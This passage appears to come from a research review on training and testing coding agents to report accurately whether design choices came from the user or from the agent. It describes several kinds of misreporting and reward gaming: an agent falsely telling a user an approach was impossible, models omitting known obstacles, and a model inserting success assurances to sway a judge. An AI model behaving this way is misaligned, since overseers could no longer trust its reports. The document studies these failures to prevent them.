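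Zeng and colleagues found no consistent advantage for models predicting their own behaviour. They trained two small models to predict how often a change to a prompt would alter an answer, and the stronger one, from the Qwen family, predicted a Llama model's behaviour better than the Llama model did. A different pair of models did show an advantage for self-prediction. Both studies concern what a model would do, which is not fully visible in any record. An agent may have even less of an advantage in reporting who asked for pandas, because that is visible in the record.

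To separate these effects, the test needs two outside readers: a fresh copy of the agent's model and a stronger model from another company. If the agent beats the fresh copy, something from the live session helped, perhaps its hidden reasoning. If the stronger model beats both, general ability matters more. Neither model should have written the answer key, and whoever compares the reports with the key should not know which model wrote which report.

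### Removing earlier messages

The results could change a great deal once the agent has lost part of the conversation. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied side constraints, which are instructions about how to carry out a task, such as "use pandas". When they inserted these into long conversations, only 17% on average survived compaction. They also examined 126 constraints that occurred naturally in GitHub issues given to coding agents, and no method kept more than 28.6% of them. Retention depended heavily on the method and the conversation. GPT-5.4-mini kept between 6.7% and 98% of the inserted constraints, depending on the setting.

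Some natural constraints survived because the agent had repeated them while working. This repetition helps the agent follow the constraints but may not help with attribution. If the only remaining trace of "Use pandas" is the agent's own remark that it will use pandas, the agent could easily mistake the instruction for its own choice.

Woolford and Suzuki point out that after compaction, an agent has to infer its earlier intentions from what remains of the record, much as an outside observer would. In the session they studied, the agent had found a way to do what the user wanted. After compaction, it built a workaround instead and wrongly told the user that the first approach was impossible. The workaround was the agent's own choice, but the user would have thought there was no alternative.

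Their experiment is also a good model for this test. They copied the session just before compaction and continued it 35 times with each compaction method. With compaction switched off, the agent kept its original direction in all 15 runs, so they could attribute most of the later changes to compaction. To test attribution reports, it would be better to copy the session after the code is finished and ask for the report with and without the earlier messages. Both reports would then describe the same code and could be checked against the same answer key.

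| Comparison | What a difference would show |
|---|---|
| The agent and a second model, both with the whole session | Whether having done the work helps |
| The agent with the whole session and after compaction | How much attribution suffers when earlier messages are gone |
| The agent and a second model, both with only the compacted session | Whether the agent makes better use of what remains |
| The agent after compaction and a second model with the whole transcript | Which of them should write the report on a long session |

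The last comparison is closest to what a team would face in practice. A third option is to have the agent open the saved transcript before writing its report.

In every condition, the reviewer should count separately how often the agent claims the user's choices as its own and how often it attributes its own choices to the user. An agent that no longer has the instruction "Use pandas" might claim the library as its own choice, or might assume that the user asked for it. If it makes the same assumption about `csv_utils.py`, which it chose itself, it wrongly credits the user. Overall accuracy could stay the same if the agent made fewer errors of one kind and more of the other.

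## Training and instructing agents to attribute choices correctly

If checks showed that a coding agent attributes design choices poorly, its developer could instruct or train it to do better. No published study appears to have trained agents on this task. The closest work trains small open models to report what influenced their answers to quiz questions.

### CREDIT

Zhou and colleagues used their removal test to create training data. Their method, CREDIT, has four steps:

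1. **Generate.** The model answers a question that comes with a suggested answer. It ends with a line that starts "RELIED ON" and names any information the answer depended on, or "none".
2. **Measure.** The model answers the question four more times without the suggestion, which shows whether the suggestion changed the answer.
3. **Relabel.** A program replaces the last line with the measured result and leaves the reasoning and the answer alone. If the suggestion changed the answer, the new line names it and adds "I would not have given this answer without it". Otherwise the line reads "none".
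4. **Fine-tune.** The model trains on its own responses with the corrected lines.

The training data needs no human labeling. It covered user suggestions, retrieved passages, tool outputs and answers from another AI. The dataset for Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, had 27,498 examples. The researchers included at most two uninfluenced answers for each influenced one, so that the model could not do well by always writing "none".

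These are the results for Qwen3-8B on user suggestions, from a test set of 105 trivia questions:

| Version of the model | Balanced accuracy | Influential suggestions left out | Other suggestions wrongly credited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.49 | 100% | 1% |
| Trained on shuffled labels | 0.50 | 78% | 22% |
| Trained to acknowledge influence in its reasoning | 0.50 | 100% | 0% |
| CREDIT | 0.86 | 14% | 14% |

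In the shuffled version, each example got the corrected line from another example chosen at random. The model learned to write such lines but not when to write them, so the improvement came from the accurate labels rather than practice with the format. CREDIT also raised the scores of three other open models, from 0.60–0.80 to 0.85–0.90.

The 0.86 score is partly due to easy cases. A model rarely gives a wrong answer that matches a wrong suggestion unless the suggestion influenced it, so a simple rule that credits the user whenever the two match scored between 0.76 and 0.89. That rule can't distinguish between answers that agree with the suggestion, because it credits the user for all of them. On those answers, CREDIT raised Qwen3-8B's score from 0.49 to 0.77.

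The matching rule is nearly right for design choices, since the label depends on what the user asked for and not on what caused the choice. But the agent has to find the request, which may be many messages back or in an instruction file.

Across user suggestions and five other kinds of information, the trained Qwen3-8B still made a mistake in 339 of 2,121 responses, or about one in six. It failed to report an influence in 197 responses and reported one that wasn't there in 142. In 139 of those 142, the answer agreed with the information, so the model was mostly mistaking agreement for influence. Both kinds of mistake were more common when the model's answers varied without the information.

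### Training on one source harms the others

An agent trained only on requests from the conversation might get worse at crediting other sources. Zhou and colleagues found this when they trained Qwen3-8B on user suggestions alone. The table gives balanced accuracy:

| Source of the information | Untrained | Trained on user suggestions only | Trained on all four sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| User suggestion | 0.49 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
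| Tool output | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.84 |
| Another AI's answer | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.81 |
| Note in the system prompt | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.63 |

In the narrow training data, the correct last line either named the user's suggestion or read "none", and the model learned to choose between those two. In a separate set of questions, it wrote "none" in 63 of 75 cases where a tool output had determined its answer.

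The four training sources did not include the system prompt, and the full training hardly helped with notes placed there. Qwen3-8B still left out 72% of the influential ones. Mentioning system prompts in the instruction raised its score only from 0.63 to 0.66. Zhou and colleagues did not test whether adding system-prompt notes to the training data would fix this. A developer training a coding agent should include standing instruction files from the start, since they may contain much of what the user specified.

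Prompts with several sources were also harder. When the researchers gave Qwen3-8B two pieces of information that supported different answers, CREDIT raised its score from 0.64 to 0.75. When another AI's answer was the influential piece, the trained Qwen models credited it in only 8% to 9% of cases. A coding session contains many more than two sources, including other agents' reviews.

### Why training the reasoning did not help

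Zhou and colleagues trained one version of the model to acknowledge influence in its reasoning, following a method Turpin and colleagues proposed in 2025. They added a sentence to the reasoning in each influenced example stating that the user's suggestion was shaping the answer. The model learned to acknowledge influence fairly well in its reasoning, with a balanced accuracy of 0.74, but its final answers stayed at 0.50.

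The failure persisted when the researchers excluded the last line of each example from training. That line could have caused the failure because it was the one the model had originally written, and in 59% of the influenced examples it was "none", so the model was trained to give the wrong report after the right reasoning. Without that line, the scores were almost the same, 0.73 in the reasoning and 0.50 in the final answer, and the model's final line credited none of the 52 influential suggestions.

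The training most likely changed only the text it targeted. Before this training, Qwen3-8B already ended with "none" when a suggestion had influenced it, and the training didn't teach it to repeat the acknowledgment at the end.

Training on only the final answer and its last line worked slightly better than training on the whole response (0.88 compared with 0.86). Training on the last line alone failed because the model stopped writing its answer in 109 of 120 responses. For a coding agent, this suggests training on the complete final message, since that is what most developers read.

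The model often drafts an attribution in its reasoning, and CREDIT doesn't correct that draft. As a related side effect, the share of responses with a draft in which the final line contradicted it rose from 2% before training to 26% after.

### Rewarding accurate explanations

Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many responses and training favours those that earn a reward. The researchers inserted a word or hint into a question and checked whether the model's answer changed. In one of their illustrations, Jordan stays late to finish a colleague's report, and the model answers that the motive is to be helpful. If Jordan *secretly* stays late, the model's answer changes to "to take credit", so its explanation should mention the secrecy.

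The reward is 1 in two cases and 0 otherwise:

- the insertion changed the answer and the explanation mentions it
- the insertion did not change the answer and the explanation does not mention it

The researchers balanced the two kinds of example, so a model that always or never mentions the insertion earns 0.5 on average. They report the correlation between whether the insertion influenced the model and whether the model mentioned it, which is 0 for either habit and 1 for a perfect model. For inserted words, training raised this correlation from near zero to 0.536 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.404 for Qwen3-8B. On an evenly balanced test set, a correlation of 0.536 corresponds to a balanced accuracy of at most about 0.77. That is below CREDIT's 0.86, but the tasks were too different for a fair comparison.

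For hints such as "My teacher believes the answer is A", the paper gives correlations of 0.664 and 0.607. It gives the same two figures for a different training method, so one pair may be a copying error.

In that second method, the models learned to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their answer. They became fairly good at it, with correlations of 0.537 and 0.552 for inserted words. But when Cheah and colleagues asked them to explain their answers, the models still tended not to mention the influence. As in the CREDIT experiments, a model could identify an influence in one format and omit it in another.

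The reward method also transferred poorly between kinds of insertion. Llama trained on inserted words reached only 0.178 on hints, and Qwen showed no such transfer. The researchers measured influence only once, before training, so some labels may have become wrong as the model changed. Part of the gain may come from the model's answers drifting towards the old labels.

Training labels that say what influenced a choice have to describe the model being trained. In *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025), training on explanations built around the model's own predictions made its explanations more faithful in most settings, with gains of 0.094 to 0.292 for models with 13 billion parameters. Training on the correct answers to the same tasks often improved faithfulness by less than 0.01 or reduced it.

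### Confessing after the answer

In 2025, Joglekar, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to write a separate confession after the main answer. According to *Split Personality Training* (2026), they rewarded honest confessions separately from the task, and the confessions missed little of the models' misbehaviour. With a single reward for both, a model could learn to hide a fault that would lower its task score.

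Confession training might not help much with design choices, because most of them are not faults. An agent asked to confess might admit that it skipped a test, but it has no reason to list `csv_utils.py`. The method also doesn't measure influence by removing information, as CREDIT does, and Zhou and colleagues note that it doesn't evaluate false attributions. It would therefore not catch an agent that confessed to following a suggestion that made no difference.

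A separate report is still useful because it could have a fixed structure and list design choices that would clutter the final message. The reward for the report could depend only on accuracy, so the agent would lose nothing by disclosing that a choice was its own.

*Split Personality Training* separates reporting from the task further than confession training does. It puts the honest reporter in an adapter, a small set of extra weights that is switched off while the main model works, so training the reporter can't change how the model does the task. Confession training could in principle make the model worse at the task, because it changes the same weights the model uses to do it.

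### What instructions achieve

Instructing a model takes much less compute than training it, but instructions did little in the CREDIT experiments. Zhou and colleagues told untrained models to name information only if their answer would have been different without it. Qwen3-8B's score rose from 0.49 to 0.51, and the larger Qwen3-14B's score fell from 0.80 to 0.72.

A longer instruction added that the model should write "none" even if it agreed with the information or had discussed it. With this wording, Qwen3-8B credited only 22% of influential suggestions and scored 0.56. Qwen3-14B credited 97% of the influential suggestions but also 46% of the others, and scored 0.76. The wording changed how often the models credited suggestions but hardly improved their ability to tell which ones had mattered. The researchers did not test these instructions on frontier models, which may follow them better.

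OpenAI had more success with a different reporting problem. It found that GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol were both more likely than GPT-6 Astra to "omit known obstacles when reporting their work", such as a missing file (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). OpenAI reports in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that instructions it added to Codex substantially reduce these omissions.

The two results are compatible because the instructions require different things. An agent that failed to open a file can report the error message in its transcript, but a model asked whether it would have answered differently without a suggestion has no record to consult. In this respect, reporting who specified pandas is more like reporting a missing file, so instructions may work better for design choices than the CREDIT results suggest, though nobody seems to have tested this.

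One reasonable instruction is to quote the user's words, or the line in the instruction file, for every choice the agent reports as specified, and to label a choice as the agent's own if it finds nothing to quote. The agent then has to search the record instead of relying on memory. The instruction won't help if the agent never noticed the choice, or if compaction has removed the user's words and the agent can't open the saved transcript.

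### A proposal for training data

Developers could make training data for design choices by adding or deleting requirements in otherwise identical tasks. The following is an untested proposal.

These labels don't require CREDIT's reruns. The trainer only needs to know what was in the request, the instruction file and the repository, and which option the agent used. Consider five versions of the orders task:

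| What the trainer puts in the task | Library in the finished code | Correct label for the library |
|---|---|---|
| The request includes "Use pandas" | pandas | Specified |
| Nothing mentions a library | pandas | Agent's own |
| Existing exports all use pandas | pandas | Inherited |
| A simulated user approves the agent's proposal of pandas | pandas | Accepted |
| The request includes "Use pandas" | `csv` | Agent's own, against the request |

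The first four versions could produce identical code, so the agent has to read the record to get the label right and can't rely on learning that pandas usually comes from the user. Such matched versions should be easy to make for choices where agents have a strong default. The agents that Zhu and colleagues tested almost always kept to their defaults, so a trainer can request the default and expect the same code the agent would have written without the request. The fifth version is needed because agents often don't follow instructions.

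A task should contain several such choices, and the trainer should decide at random which to specify and which to leave to the agent. Otherwise the agent might learn that libraries are always specified and function names never are. The trainer then runs the agent, checks which options it used, and corrects only the attribution report, as CREDIT corrects only the last line.

Deleting a requirement before the run is safer than deleting it from a finished transcript. If the trainer removes "Use pandas" after the run, a later message in the transcript such as "I'll use pandas, as you asked" would still reveal the requirement.

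The agent will also make choices the trainer did not plan, such as creating `csv_utils.py`. If the corrected report covers only the planned choices, training on it will teach the agent to leave out the rest. The trainer has a complete list of what the task specified, so a second model can compare the finished code with that list and the original repository. Any choice that neither the list nor the repository determines, and that the simulated user did not approve, is the agent's own.

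Training should include separate examples of compacted sessions. If the summary has dropped the instruction "Use pandas" and the corrected report still labels pandas as specified, the agent learns to guess. It should instead open the saved transcript or, if there isn't one, report the origin as unknown.

The same pairs of tasks can also serve as removal tests. Rerunning a coding task is expensive, but one rerun may be enough for training. CREDIT scored 0.83 with one rerun per question instead of four.

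### How the training could go wrong

An agent that earns a point for every correctly attributed choice, with no penalty for length, will list everything. It could also split one choice into three to earn more points. Either a length limit or scoring only the choices that maintainers have rated as worth reporting would prevent this. The complete list could go in a separate file.

Penalizing wrong entries can instead lead a model to leave things out. The models that Cheah and colleagues trained wrote shorter explanations, especially when the explanations mentioned no influence. The researchers interpret this as a way to avoid mentioning something by mistake, and warn that shorter explanations may omit context a reader needs. An agent could similarly avoid errors by reporting only pandas and the route, which the user obviously specified. The reward therefore has to penalize omissions as well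 as wrong labels.

Adding requirements to tasks could also teach the agent to credit the user by default, if most of the choices in the training data are specified. Zhou and colleagues saw the reverse when they trained Qwen3-8B with a version of Cheah and colleagues' reward. The suggestion had made no difference in about 79% of responses, so a model could earn most of the reward by never crediting the user. After training, the model still credited only 2% to 5% of influential suggestions, and its balanced accuracy was 0.51. Zhou and colleagues had not balanced the examples and had left out two other parts of the original method, so their result doesn't show that the method fails.

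The training data should balance choices the user specified with choices the agent made, so that the agent gains no advantage by always giving the same answer. It should also include near misses, such as a user who mentions Excel without asking for a special marker, a user who approves streaming but has never heard of `csv_utils.py`, or a question tool that returns an empty answer. If the agent has to quote its source, a program can check whether the user wrote those words. This check catches invented approvals but not a real "yes" that the agent applies to the wrong choice, so the program also needs the trainer's label for who made the choice.

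If a language model scores the reports, it may reward confident wording. Yang and colleagues cite evidence that confident closing language can sway such judges. They also describe Qwen-AgentWorld, where a model that predicts the results of tool calls learned to insert assurances of success. Its scores from the judge rose, but its predictions did not become more accurate. Some judges are harder to fool; in another study they cite, a fixed persuasive response with no information about the task won less than 1% of comparisons. Trainers can largely avoid the problem by having the agent choose the origin of each design choice from a fixed list and comparing its answer with the known label, so that wording does not affect the score.

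Fixed wording can mislead human readers too. Annotators examined 50 cases where the CREDIT-trained model had credited information that did not count as influential. All 50 ended with "I would not have given this answer without it", because the training had paired that sentence with every credit. A coding agent trained to write "as you requested" would probably sound just as certain when it was wrong. Quoting the request is better because the reader can check the quotation.

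An agent might also change its work to make its report easier to get right. In Zhou and colleagues' reinforcement learning run, the model's share of correct answers rose from 63% in the first 20 steps to a cumulative 79% by step 280. One way to earn the reward was to ignore the user's suggestion, which made "none" the correct report. A coding agent could ask the user to approve every file name, so that its own choices became accepted ones, or avoid useful additions that it would have to disclose. Training on corrected reports from finished sessions carries less of this risk because it doesn't reward the agent for changing the code. The trainer should still compare task success and the number of questions per session before and after training.
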